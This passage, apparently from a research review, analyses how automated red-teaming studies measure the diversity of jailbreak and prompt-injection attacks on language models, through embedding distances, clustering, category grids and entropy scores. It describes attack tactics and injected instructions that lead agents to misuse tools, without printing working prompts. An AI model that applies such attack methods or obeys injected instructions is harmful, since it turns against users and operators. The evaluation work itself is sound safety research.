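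Liu and Shu's replacement test needs no new embeddings and would also work on attacks. Every attack would be swapped for a random one of equal length from the combined pool. If the two searches still differed by the same amount, the difference would not be evidence that their content differs. To correct for length, Liu and Shu compute similarity separately within five length groups and average the results.

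### Taking the goal out

Embedding distance tends to depend mostly on topic, because encoders learn mainly from pairs of texts that share a subject, and attacks often devote more words to the goal than to the method. Two attacks that use the same tactic for different goals can therefore have embeddings that are far apart. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that more varied embeddings don't necessarily mean more varied attack styles or risk categories.

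One remedy is to compare only attacks that share a goal. Tava, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) and *PLAGUE* (2025) all do this. But the average distance within goals doesn't measure whether tactics recur across goals. An attacker that used the same tactic for every goal would score as low as one that used a different tactic for each goal. Goals with only one successful attack also drop out of the average, because they have no pair to compare.

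Beutel and colleagues instead try to remove the goal from each embedding. They treat an attack's embedding as the sum of a part that reflects its goal and a part that reflects its style or tactics. The goal part lies in the subspace spanned by the goals' embeddings, which means that it is some weighted sum of them. To find it for an attack with embedding *a*, they first compute perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace, and put them in the columns of a matrix *Q*. The goal part is the point *Qc* in the subspace that lies closest to *a*, where *c* is a list of weights. At the closest point, the remainder *a* − *Qc* is perpendicular to every column of *Q*:

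*Q*ᵀ(*a* − *Qc*) = 0, so *c* = (*Q*ᵀ*Q*)⁻¹*Q*ᵀ*a*

The goal part is then *Pa*, with *P* = *Q*(*Q*ᵀ*Q*)⁻¹*Q*ᵀ. Subtracting it leaves the part meant to reflect style:

*a*(style) = *a* − *Pa*

Four-number embeddings are enough to show the effect. Suppose two goals lie along the first two axes and two tactics along the last two.

| Attack | Goal | Tactic | Embedding | After removing the goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
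| X | 1 | 1 | (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0) |
| Y | 2 | 1 | (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0) |
| Z | 1 | 2 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0, 0.6) |

Before the projection, X is closer to Z, which shares its goal (distance 0.36), than to Y, which shares its tactic (0.64). Afterwards, the distance from X to Y is 0 and the distance from X to Z is 1. Beutel and colleagues use distances computed after such a projection both to report diversity and to reward the attacker during training.

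The projection works perfectly in the example because goals and tactics have separate axes. An encoder's training doesn't guarantee that separation. Beutel and colleagues define the subspace using example attacks that state the goals, so the projection can also remove any phrasing or tactic those examples contain. Each independent goal removes one dimension, so 384 independent goals would leave nothing to compare in a 384-number embedding. The subspace also depends on the goals in the current batch, so style distances from different batches are not strictly comparable.

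The projection can also remove too little, because it leaves whatever the goals' embeddings don't span, including tone, slang, length and the incidental details of a story. Beutel and colleagues print examples from an attacker they rewarded for style, and some later attempts differ from earlier ones largely in slang and a chatty closing remark, which change the style in the everyday sense but are hardly a new tactic. Beutel and colleagues also found that the attacker could raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text, and they introduced a penalty for long attacks.

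Cosine distance also ignores the length of the vectors it compares. If the goal accounts for almost all of an attack's embedding, the remainder after projection is tiny and may be mostly noise, but it counts as much as a large one. Liu and Shu found that a similar operation, subtracting the average embedding and rescaling what remains, could reverse a real effect. Projected distances are also on a different scale from unprojected ones (for one untrained attacker, 0.67 after projection and 0.24 before), so a high style score alone is not evidence of many tactics.

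Song and colleagues use a related score for their main results. They remove the subspace of the attacks' intents and then compare an attacker's prompts across the whole benchmark, rather than within one goal at a time. The formula they start from halves each cosine distance, so 0.2 on its scale corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.4.

### Embedding something other than the prompt

Some recent work compares differences between embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves. Deng and colleagues subtract the embedding of the nearest unsuccessful prompt from that of each successful one, then measure how varied these differences are. Each difference is meant to isolate the smallest change that turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. If the search tried no similar unsuccessful prompt, however, the difference will also include a change of subject.

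Tava embeds short descriptions of seven tactics and labels each successful attack with the closest one. This measures tactics directly, but an attack that combines two tactics still gets only one label. The labels also come from the same encoder as the distances, so Tava doesn't treat them as independent evidence. *PIPETTE* keeps a numerical dictionary of strategies, and an attack that repeats a stored strategy earns almost no reward for coverage.

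Other scores include the target's replies. *PLAGUE* embeds the whole dialogue between attacker and target. *RedTopic* (2025) embeds each prompt with its reply and compares each pair with its nearest neighbours. It considers safety classifiers as encoders, because they respond to the kind of harm. Replies matter most when the prompt stays the same. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) samples many replies to one fixed query to find rare unsafe ones, so a score based only on prompts would give every such set a diversity of zero.

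In the shop example, embedding the replies would help with Set B, where nearly identical questions led to four very different answers that an encoder would probably place well apart. It would not help with Set A, where the replies concern four different products or services. Similar replies can also have different causes. If the chatbot opened another customer's record and found an older purchase, it would refuse the refund in the same words as it did after misreading a date.

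A score could also compare the target's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Such scores do not appear to be common in red teaming. They would at least depend on the target, whereas the distance between two prompts is the same whichever model is under test.

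## What do cluster counts and attack-category coverage measure?

An average distance of 0.4 gives a developer little idea of how many kinds of failure a search has found. Many researchers therefore group the failures and count the groups. The groups may be clusters, which an algorithm forms from the failures themselves, or categories from a predefined list, which coverage scores require.

### Setting the number of clusters

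The best-known clustering method, *k*-means, takes the number of clusters, *k*, as an input. The program picks *k* provisional centres and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings and reassigns the texts, repeating until nothing changes. The result has *k* clusters whether the texts fall naturally into two groups or two hundred. The data are only a limited guide to choosing *k*. With the best placement of the centres, the total squared distance from texts to centres keeps falling as *k* rises, and reaches zero when every text has its own cluster, so somebody has to decide when further splitting stops being worthwhile.

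Perez and colleagues used *k*-means to group the roughly 18,000 questions that their untrained attacker had used to provoke offensive replies. They represented each question by the average of its word embeddings and formed 100 clusters, with about 184 questions in each on average. The clusters made the questions easier to review, because a reader could look at a few from each cluster instead of reading all 18,000. In one cluster, the questions invited the chatbot to imagine acting without consequences, and it went along with the premise. In two others, about memorable moments and favourite things, it gave vulgar replies. Perez and colleagues concluded that the chatbot's training data or instructions needed more examples of a speaker rejecting a premise or declining to answer.

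For this purpose, 50 clusters or 200 would probably have worked about as well. The researchers chose 100 before the program ran, so it doesn't estimate how many kinds of failure the chatbot has. The clusters they print don't correspond to kinds of failure either. Vulgar replies turned up in two of them, and the "favourite" cluster includes both a song lyric and a curse word, probably because the questions share a word, which makes their averaged word embeddings similar. Perez and colleagues advise examining small groups of failures as well as large ones, since a failure that is rare among generated questions may be more common in real use.

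### Setting a distance instead

Threshold clustering groups texts whose embeddings are closer than a chosen distance, so the number of clusters depends on that distance. Suppose twelve messages to the shop's chatbot each produce a failure. Four are about refunds, four about discounts and four about deliveries. Each subject has two pairs of close paraphrases. The chatbot misreads a date in reply to one pair and opens the wrong customer's record in reply to the other. Paraphrases are 0.10 apart, other messages on the same subject are 0.30 apart, and messages on different subjects are 0.70 apart.

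| Threshold | Clusters | Contents of each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | One message |
| 0.20 | 6 | A pair of paraphrases |
| 0.50 | 3 | All four messages on one subject |
| 0.80 | 1 | All twelve messages |

Each of these counts is valid. Someone removing duplicates would want six clusters, and someone writing a summary for the shop's managers might want three. But the twelve failures have two causes, and no threshold gives two clusters, because each cause produces failures on all three subjects.

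The cluster count also depends on the rule for joining texts. Suppose ten messages form a series, each 0.10 from the next, and the distances add up along the series. With a threshold of 0.15, a program that links any two messages closer than the threshold puts all ten in one cluster, although the first and last are 0.90 apart. A program that requires every pair within a cluster to be closer than 0.15 produces five clusters.

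Density clustering has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of texts. It starts a cluster only where at least that many texts lie within the radius of some text, and it labels isolated texts as noise. With a minimum of three, the twelve shop messages form three clusters at a radius of 0.50, but at 0.20 they form none and all twelve are labeled noise. Setting isolated texts aside suits an analyst looking for common complaints, but an isolated failure may be the only sign of a serious fault, so a red team should also read the texts labeled as noise.

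The cluster count also depends on the encoder. Joining texts with a similarity above 0.75 would merge most of the Reddit comments described earlier with DeBERTa-v3, but probably very few with mpnet.

### Over five thousand tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports a much larger count, about 5,700 clusters of jailbreak tactics from people's ordinary conversations with chatbots. The researchers began with two public collections of such conversations and took single-message exchanges that a moderation filter had flagged. They kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that also drew a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. After reading about 200 of these, they wrote definitions of 35 tactics.

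GPT-4 then noted every tactic it recognised in each prompt and defined any that was not on the list. It recorded 105,438 mentions of tactics, or 6.26 per prompt. To remove repeats, the researchers embedded and clustered the definitions rather than the names, because GPT-4 sometimes gave the same tactic very different names. A clustering threshold of 0.75 gave 5,688 clusters.

The items in these clusters are therefore GPT-4's descriptions. Clustering may separate two descriptions of the same trick if their wording differs enough, or group two different tricks if GPT-4 described both vaguely. The 35 starting tactics are also narrow. The list counts two data formats for a request as separate tactics, includes asking politely, and has an entry for unusual harmful requests, which describes a goal rather than a tactic. Tactics added later will probably be just as narrow. The procedure also doesn't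 test which tactics had any effect. A prompt with six tactics may succeed because of one of them, or because the model would have answered the plain request anyway.

*WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that the users' prompts contain a richer set of tactics than other sources. The last column below is calculated from its counts.

| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Mentions of tactics | Clusters | Clusters per 100 mentions |
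|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 | 5.4 |
| DAN, a collection of jailbreak templates | 666 | 4,378 | 510 | 11.6 |
| PAIR, a method in which a language model revises attacks | 400 | 1,854 | 162 | 8.7 |
| HH-RLHF, a set of safety-training data | 500 | 884 | 66 | 7.5 |

The users' prompts have by far the most clusters and the fewest clusters per mention. Both results are expected from a much larger collection, because new prompts keep adding clusters but increasingly repeat old ones. A fair comparison would draw equal-sized samples from each source, as Lee and colleagues did for self-BLEU. The number of tactics per prompt doesn't depend on collection size in this way. It was 6.26 for users' prompts, 4.64 for PAIR's and 6.57 for the DAN templates.

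The result also depends on whether the program compares whole attacks or the tactics in them. *WildTeaming at Scale* separately counts unique successful attacks, treating two as different if their embeddings have a similarity below 0.75. Against the open chatbot Vicuna, attacks from AutoDAN, a method that starts from human-written jailbreaks, had an average similarity of 0.97, and AutoDAN could not find a second unique attack. Yet its attacks contained 36 clusters of tactics, while PAIR's, with an average similarity of 0.53, contained 27. This is probably because the human-written jailbreaks are long and combine many tactics, so near-copies of a few prompts can contain dozens of tactics.

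### One prompt per cell

Coverage starts from a list of what a search should find. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) built its search around such a list, a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. In this report's terms, the risk categories are broad kinds of goal and the attack styles are tactics.

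At each step, the program picks an existing prompt and a cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts do badly. The attacker rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's category and style. If the cell is occupied, a judge compares the target's reply to the new prompt with its reply to the old one, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe reply.

After the program ran for 2,000 steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, an open model from Meta, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the stored prompts produced unsafe replies. Each cell holds one prompt, so this attack success rate is also the coverage, with about 92 of 100 cells containing a failure. It is not comparable with a success rate over every input tried, because the program has already discarded less effective prompts.

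In another experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of cells that are not empty. Their search for trivia questions that the target would answer wrongly filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch. But a filled cell can hold a question that the target did not answer wrongly, so 97% is not the share of cells with a failure. Readers comparing coverage scores need to check which of these two quantities each paper reports.

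Several cells can also hold copies of the same prompt, because one prompt may fit several categories. For example, a message can involve both fraud and cybercrime. To prevent this, Samvelyan and colleagues use a filter that rejects a rewritten prompt if its wording is too close to the original. They ran the search with and without the filter.

| | Prompts that succeed | Self-BLEU | Compression ratio |
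|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 92% | 0.42 | 3.10 |
| Without the filter | 99% | 0.79 | 6.35 |

Without the filter, coverage rose from 92 to 99 cells, but the wording became far more repetitive because the attacker reused effective prompts across cells. A higher number of filled cells can therefore represent fewer different attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that this reuse can be useful, since a prompt that works in many categories may reveal a weakness unrelated to any of them.

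Storing one prompt per cell also hides how many other failures belong in that cell. Samvelyan and colleagues trained the target to refuse prompts from twelve completed grids, and its failure rate on prompts from three further grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search on the retrained model still found failures in 39% of the cells. Most of the improvement was real, but the first searches had not found every failure in those cells.

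### How evenly failures fill the categories

Suppose two searches each find 100 failures across a list of four attack categories. Both have full coverage, even though the first finds 25 failures in every category and the second finds 97 in one category and one in each of the other three.

He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, use two indices that distinguish such cases. If *p*ₖ is the share of failures in category *k*, and the list has *K* categories, the indices are:

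normalised Shannon entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ / ln *K*

Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²

Entropy is at most ln *K*, so dividing by ln *K* gives a normalised version, called Shannon evenness, that runs from 0 to 1. The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two failures drawn at random with replacement belong to different categories. Its maximum is 1 − 1/*K*, or 0.75 for four categories.

For the uneven search, the entropy is −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01), or 0.168. Dividing by ln 4, which is 1.386, gives 0.12. The Gini-Simpson index is 1 − (0.97² + 3 × 0.01²), or 0.06.

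| Failures per category | Coverage | Normalised entropy | Gini-Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 4 of 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Entropy responds more to rare categories and the Gini-Simpson index more to dominant ones, so He and colleagues report both. Their program, also called ASPIRE, tests AI agents for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It labels each successful attack with a consequence (what the agent wrongly did), an injection method, and a source, such as an email or a file. He and colleagues define both indices for all three labels and report scores for consequences and methods, using four models as attackers.

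| Attacker model | Consequences: entropy | Consequences: Gini-Simpson | Methods: entropy | Methods: Gini-Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.903 | 0.736 | 0.775 | 0.674 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.874 | 0.709 | 0.765 | 0.665 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.770 | 0.623 | 0.794 | 0.680 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.593 | 0.475 | 0.768 | 0.663 |

The four attackers spread their successes over injection methods about equally well, but Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite concentrated on far fewer consequences than Gemini-3.7-Flash. Scoring only methods would not have shown this difference.

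These scores are hard to interpret without *K*, the number of categories. He et al. report 43 distinct consequences for Gemini-3.7-Flash, with a normalised entropy of 0.903 and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.736. The two scores can't both describe 43 categories, because that entropy would imply an index of at least 0.93. They may come from a shorter list of broad types, or from averages over separate test environments.

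*Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) extended the grid search by giving the attacker feedback on earlier attempts, and applied both indices to the success rates in 11 risk categories. The original search, run as a baseline, has an evenness of 0.89 even though it never succeeded in two of the categories. Recalculating the score with *K* counting only the nine categories with a success gives 0.97. With all 11 categories counted, evenness would still be 0.89 if every success rate were ten times lower, because the index uses only proportions. Evenness therefore needs to be reported with coverage and the number of failures.

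The design of a search can also produce high evenness. A grid with ten cells for each of ten risk categories can hold at most ten failures per category. If 92 of its 100 cells contain a failure, the evenness over risk categories is at least 0.98, whichever cells are empty. By contrast, a search that samples freely from a target with one especially weak area should return an uneven set.

### Who assigns the labels?

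In the grid search, the label comes from the instruction to the attacker. If the instruction is to write a role-play prompt about fraud, the result goes into the cell for role-play and fraud. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because a classifier might put prompts in the wrong cells, and partly because an attacker without assigned categories could miss some entirely. But the attacker may not follow the instruction, and then the label is wrong. One of their two judges, Llama Guard, checks whether the reply violates the cell's risk category. The other, GPT-4, checks only whether the reply is unsafe in any way, and neither judge checks the attack style.

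The injection methods in ASPIRE also come from instructions to the attacker. Fixed rules check consequences by testing whether the agent called the relevant tool and whether the expected effect occurred, so the consequence labels deserve more trust. However, the attacker can add new consequences during a run. Its instructions forbid synonyms, but the total still depends on how finely it divides consequences.

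Labels can also come from a model that reads the finished attack, like GPT-4 in *WildTeaming at Scale*, or from a person. Human labels are imperfect too. When Samvelyan and colleagues had 100 pairs of prompts and replies rated as safe or unsafe, human raters agreed with each other on 83%, with GPT-4 on 81% and with Llama Guard on 78%. Choosing among ten attack styles is presumably harder than choosing between safe and unsafe.

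Coverage is very sensitive to labelling errors because one wrong label can make an empty category count as covered. Suppose a search finds 1,000 failures that all belong to one of ten categories. A model labels 95% of them correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine categories, which get five or six each on average. The chance that a given one of the nine stays empty is about 0.4%, so coverage will very probably be complete. With only 100 failures, about five categories would count as covered. Coverage would therefore rise during the search only because there were more labels to get wrong. Normalised entropy for the 1,000 failures would be about 0.13, which would reveal the problem. Real labelling errors tend to fall in neighbouring categories, so some empty categories would be covered sooner than in this example and others later.

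False alarms by the judge have the same effect. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies, independently each time, 100 attempts have a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of filling a category that contains no real failures. A search that keeps whichever reply the judge rates worst may also select for the judge's mistakes. In a cybersecurity test by Samvelyan and colleagues, an automatic evaluator counted a failure in every cell of a 100-cell grid for each of four targets. Human experts examined one run per target and confirmed 94%, 92%, 80% and 80% of the failures. A person could check every cell in a grid of this size, which would catch both false alarms and mislabelled attacks.

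### Failures outside the list

Even with perfect labels, full coverage means only that every category on the list contains at least one failure. Suppose the shop's engineers list five categories: gift cards, memberships, discounts, product advice and returns. Set A covers four of them with one fault, and Set B covers one with four faults. B4, in which the chatbot opens another customer's record, would count under returns because the list has no privacy category. The engineers could find failures in all five categories and still not notice that the chatbot mixes up its customers' data.

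Assigning categories in advance makes missing categories harder to discover, because the attacker only writes for the categories it receives. Samvelyan and colleagues name the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that later systems might find categories automatically. Clustering can help, since a cluster of failures that fits no category well is a reason to extend the list. Whether more varied embeddings lead to more categories is a separate empirical question.

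A category list sometimes leaves out risks because the judge doesn't support them. Toh and colleagues used only the 11 risk categories that their judge supports from a 13-category taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium. A search could cover all 11 without testing the other two.

The choice of list can also make a headline figure look better. *ASPIRE* summarizes its results as near-complete coverage, with 98.4% of tools and 100% of environments. The 98.4% covers only tools that an agent uses to read information (60 of 61). Of the tools that change something, such as those that send money or delete files, the search exploited 52 of 90. The 100% is 27 of 27 environments, but the paper elsewhere counts 40 injection environments, so the two counts must use different lists.

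### Why coverage is still worth reporting

Despite these problems, coverage is easier to interpret than most other diversity scores. An empty cell for fraud by role play shows what the search failed to find, and anyone who doubts a filled cell can read the prompt in it. A Vendi score of 3.8 doesn't show which failures are missing or which prompts to check. The categories can also come from a policy. If a company forbids its chatbot to do ten things, using those ten as categories shows which prohibitions the search got the chatbot to break, information that an average distance doesn't provide.

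Methods with similar success rates can also differ in coverage. He et al. tested one version of their program that only developed vulnerabilities it had already identified, and another that only looked for new ones. Their success rates were 45.5% and 40.0%, but the first found 24 distinct combinations of consequence, method and source, while the second found 81.

A developer can reuse the same list after a repair, or on another model, and compare the results category by category, provided the attacker, the labelling and the judge stay the same. When Toh and colleagues ran the original grid search on Llama 2-chat 7B, its success rate was 54%, compared with the 92% that Samvelyan and colleagues had reported for the same target. The two studies used different categories and judges, but Toh and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their attacker, which was a tenth of the size. A stronger attacker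 may therefore be able to fill many of the cells that a weaker one leaves empty.

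## Do the scores agree with each other and with human readers?

Papers that report several diversity scores usually do so for reassurance, because if a set of attacks looks varied by every score, the result probably doesn't come from a quirk of one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence the more the scores have in common, and even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a person reading the attacks would call them varied.

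### Four ways of counting words

Perez and colleagues acknowledged that BLEU has limitations, so they also scored their questions by the share of unique three-word sequences, the entropy of word sequences, and the Zipf coefficient. The Zipf coefficient describes how steeply word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. In most texts, the frequency of the *r*-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/*r*ˢ, where *s* is the coefficient. A higher value means that a few words make up more of the text. The untrained attacker's questions had a coefficient of 0.563, so on the fitted curve the tenth most common word appears 27% as often as the most common one. For the reinforcement-learning attacker with the weakest penalty, the coefficient was 0.943, so the tenth most common word appears 11% as often.

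The table ranks the six attackers built on the full-sized Gopher, together with the paid workers, from most varied (1) to least varied (7).

| Source of the questions | Self-BLEU | Zipf coefficient | Unique three-word sequences | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker without training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Same attacker, shown examples of its earlier questions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Paid human workers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
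| Attacker trained to imitate its earlier successes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Without the paid workers, the columns for all four scores would be identical. This agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because all four scores count words in the same texts. Repeating the word "invisible", for example, raises the overlap between questions, lowers the share of unique sequences, lowers the entropy and steepens the frequency curve.

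The agreement also depends on large differences between the attackers. Perez and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a smaller attacker of 7 billion parameters. They compared the untrained version with four others that were given earlier questions as examples. These four differed in how strongly the choice of examples favored questions that had drawn offensive replies. Self-BLEU stayed between 32.5 and 33.7 for all five versions. The version with the strongest preference ranked last on self-BLEU, second on unique sequences and joint first on the Zipf coefficient. Differences this small probably mean nothing, and Perez and colleagues describe the scores as similar.

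Across the same five versions, however, the share of offensive questions rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, and the share of offensive replies from 4.3% to 13.4%. Any reader would notice the change in the questions, yet none of the word counts changed much. A set with many offensive questions can be as varied in its wording as a set with few, so the scores weren't wrong. But a steady self-BLEU is poor evidence that a search is still producing the same kinds of question.

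### Distance with and without the goal

Beutel and colleagues compared two scores that differ more than these do. The first, which this report calls overall diversity, is the mean cosine distance between attacks. The second, style diversity, is the same mean computed after the projection that tries to remove each attack's goal from its embedding.

Beutel and colleagues ran two experiments, both with GPT-4 Turbo as the target and an attacker about the size of GPT-3.5. In one, the attacker tried to make the target produce unsafe content. In the other, it wrote prompt injections asking for something irrelevant to the user's request, such as a particular link or phrase. The test sets held 654 goals for unsafe content and 1,102 for prompt injection, none of them used in training. Each attacker made ten attempts at every goal. Beutel and colleagues scored all the first attempts together, then all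 the second attempts, and so on, and averaged the ten scores. They trained each method three times.

The simplest trained attacker, labelled "plain" below, was rewarded using a moderation filter that flags unsafe replies. The "curiosity" attacker, a method from earlier work, was also rewarded for differing from its recent attacks. The other three came from Beutel and colleagues. Their single-step attacker was rewarded partly for achieving the assigned goal and for staying close to a varied set of examples. Their two multi-step attackers were also rewarded for differing from their earlier attempts, with the difference measured by ordinary distance for one and style distance for the other.

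The table below shows the results for unsafe content. "Success" means that the moderation filter flagged the reply. The last column counts only replies that did what the assigned goal asked for.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success | Assigned goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 | – |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0 |
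| Curiosity | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Single-step | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Multi-step, ordinary distance | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Multi-step, style distance | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

The two diversity scores agree on most of the order, with the untrained attacker first and the plain one last, but they disagree about which multi-step attacker is more diverse. Neither lead is secure, since across the three training runs the overall scores are 0.15 ± 0.03 and 0.14 ± 0.02, and the style scores are 0.38 ± 0.14 and 0.48 ± 0.04. The reversal is also expected, because each attacker leads on the score it was rewarded for in training. Beutel and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that their method works as intended. But it also means that which of the two attackers looks more diverse depends on the score used to compare them.

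The attackers rank differently again in the last column. Beutel and colleagues had no direct measure of how varied the goals were, so they checked how often an attack achieved the goal it had been given. The assigned goals were varied, so an attacker that kept to them would produce varied misbehaviour. The single-step attacker achieved its assigned goal five times as often as either multi-step attacker, although it scores worse than both of them on both distances. Its rate was still only 15%, because the trained attackers mostly drifted towards whatever set off the moderation filter, which a success rate of 89% does not show.

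In the prompt-injection experiment, no general filter could judge success, because adding a link is harmless in one conversation and a failure in another. The attackers therefore earned their success reward only by achieving the assigned goal.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Single-step | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Multi-step, ordinary distance | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
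| Multi-step, style distance | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Overall diversity barely separates these attackers. Their scores range from 0.20 to 0.23, a spread smaller than the 0.04 margin on one of the scores. This is probably because every successful attack had to mention its own link, phrase or question, which kept attacks on different goals distinct whatever else they shared. In the unsafe-content experiment, an attacker could ignore its goals and send nearly the same message every time, so overall diversity could fall to 0.02. The score might therefore not have revealed a similarly repetitive attacker in this experiment.

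Style diversity ranges more widely here, from 0.50 to 0.78, but only the untrained attacker is clearly separate from the others. The single-step attacker and the first multi-step attacker differ by 0.06, and each score has a margin of about 0.15.

In both experiments, the untrained attacker has the highest diversity on both scores and succeeds 1 to 2% of the time. These scores cover every attack, including failed ones. For unsafe content, 1% of 6,540 attempts is about 65 successes, so the diversity score of 0.24 almost entirely reflects messages that the target handled properly.

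### Counting only the successes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *OpenRT* by defining diversity as the mean cosine distance between successful prompts only. They tested 20 models with OpenRT, a program that runs 37 published attack methods through a common interface. The table shows some of their diversity results, which are for GPT-5.2. All the success rates are multiples of 0.5%, which fits a list of 200 harmful requests, so the third column assumes that number.

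| Method | Success | Implied number of successes | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 99.0% | 198 | 0.820 |
| PAIR | 38.5% | 77 | 0.787 |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 4 | 0.599 |
| Mousetrap | 97.5% | 195 | 0.174 |
| JOOD | 65.0% | 130 | below 0.001 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.5% | 1 | below 0.001 |
| HADES | 0.0% | 0 | 0.604 |

Diversity and success are only loosely related. The five methods with a stated diversity above 0.70 all succeeded on more than 30% of the requests, against an average of 23% for all the methods tested on GPT-5.2. But EvoSynth and Mousetrap both succeed almost every time and are at opposite ends of the range in diversity, and Wang and colleagues place a tree-search method that succeeded 11% of the time among the most diverse.

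A higher score is weak evidence that a method explores a broader range of strategies, although Wang and colleagues interpret it that way. Each prompt pursues a different request, and embedding distance depends heavily on the request. A method that rewrites each request in ordinary prose will preserve the differences between requests, while one that places each request inside the same long template will lose most of them. The average distance between the 200 plain requests would be a useful baseline. If it were already 0.78, for example, PAIR's score of 0.787 would show almost nothing about PAIR.

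The number of successes matters too. EvoSynth's 198 successes form 19,503 pairs, while AutoDAN's four form only six, so one unusual AutoDAN prompt would affect half of its pairs.

The strangest result is for Rainbow Teaming. Samvelyan and colleagues designed it to produce variety by filling a grid of risk categories and attack styles, but here it shows almost none. The cause could be the metric, the new version of the program or the method itself.

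The simplest explanation for Rainbow Teaming's near-zero diversity score is that one success forms no pairs, so the formula divides zero by zero, and a program may well print the result as 0. The score would then carry no information about Rainbow Teaming. But HADES has a diversity of 0.604 with no successes, which the formula can't produce from successes alone. Either the diversity scores include failed prompts, or they come from different runs than the success rates. If they include failed prompts, the near-zero score means that Rainbow Teaming returned almost the same text for every request.

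That could be a result of adapting the method to OpenRT. The original search returns a whole grid of prompts and isn't aimed at a particular request, whereas OpenRT gives each method one request and expects an attack for it. If the adapted version kept returning the same stored prompt, its diversity would be near zero, and its success would depend largely on whether that prompt worked on the target. Its results on other models fit this explanation. It succeeded 96.5% of the time on Hunyuan-A13B and 73.5% on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but only 5.5% on Mistral Large 3, where several simpler methods succeeded more than 95% of the time. This is still a guess, and confirming it would require checking the stored prompts.

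The method itself is the least likely cause. In the original experiments, its prompts had a self-BLEU of 0.42, well below the score of 1 that identical texts would get. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* also reran the search on three other models, where it filled 40% to 66% of a 154-cell grid. Near-identical prompts could hardly have filled even 60 cells, since each cell is a different combination of risk and style.

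JOOD needs a separate explanation, since 130 successes are enough for an average. It is one of two methods in the comparison that attack through images and have a diversity below 0.001. Wang and colleagues name a text-only encoder as their embedding model. If the text accompanying the images stays the same, the diversity would be zero however much the images differed. A score below 0.001 might therefore result from a single success for one method and from images the encoder did not process for another, but a reader of the chart would take both scores to mean repetitive attacks.

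### Embeddings against styles and risks

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* makes the strongest case against embedding distance as a target. It uses 154 cells, one for each pairing of 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles, and reports two scores. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one prompt. The quality-diversity (QD) score adds up the judge's confidence that the reply was unsafe across all filled cells, so its maximum is 154.

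The QD-score estimates how many filled cells contain failures. Ordinary benchmark prompts filled 12% of the grid on Gemma-2-9B, or about 18 cells, but their QD-score was 2.2. That is an average confidence of 0.12 per filled cell, so the judge rated most of those replies safe.

The main comparison is between three kinds of attacker, all trained from the same fine-tuned model. The first learns only from success. The second is trained with GFlowNets, a method that makes the attacker produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. The paper describes this method as taking only embedding diversity into account. The third kind uses the paper's own method, which trains several attackers and rewards each one for prompts that match its assigned risk categories and styles.

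| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B: coverage, QD-score | Gemma-2-9B: coverage, QD-score | Qwen2.5-7B: coverage, QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for success only | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| Trained with GFlowNets | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| Rewarded for risk and style | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

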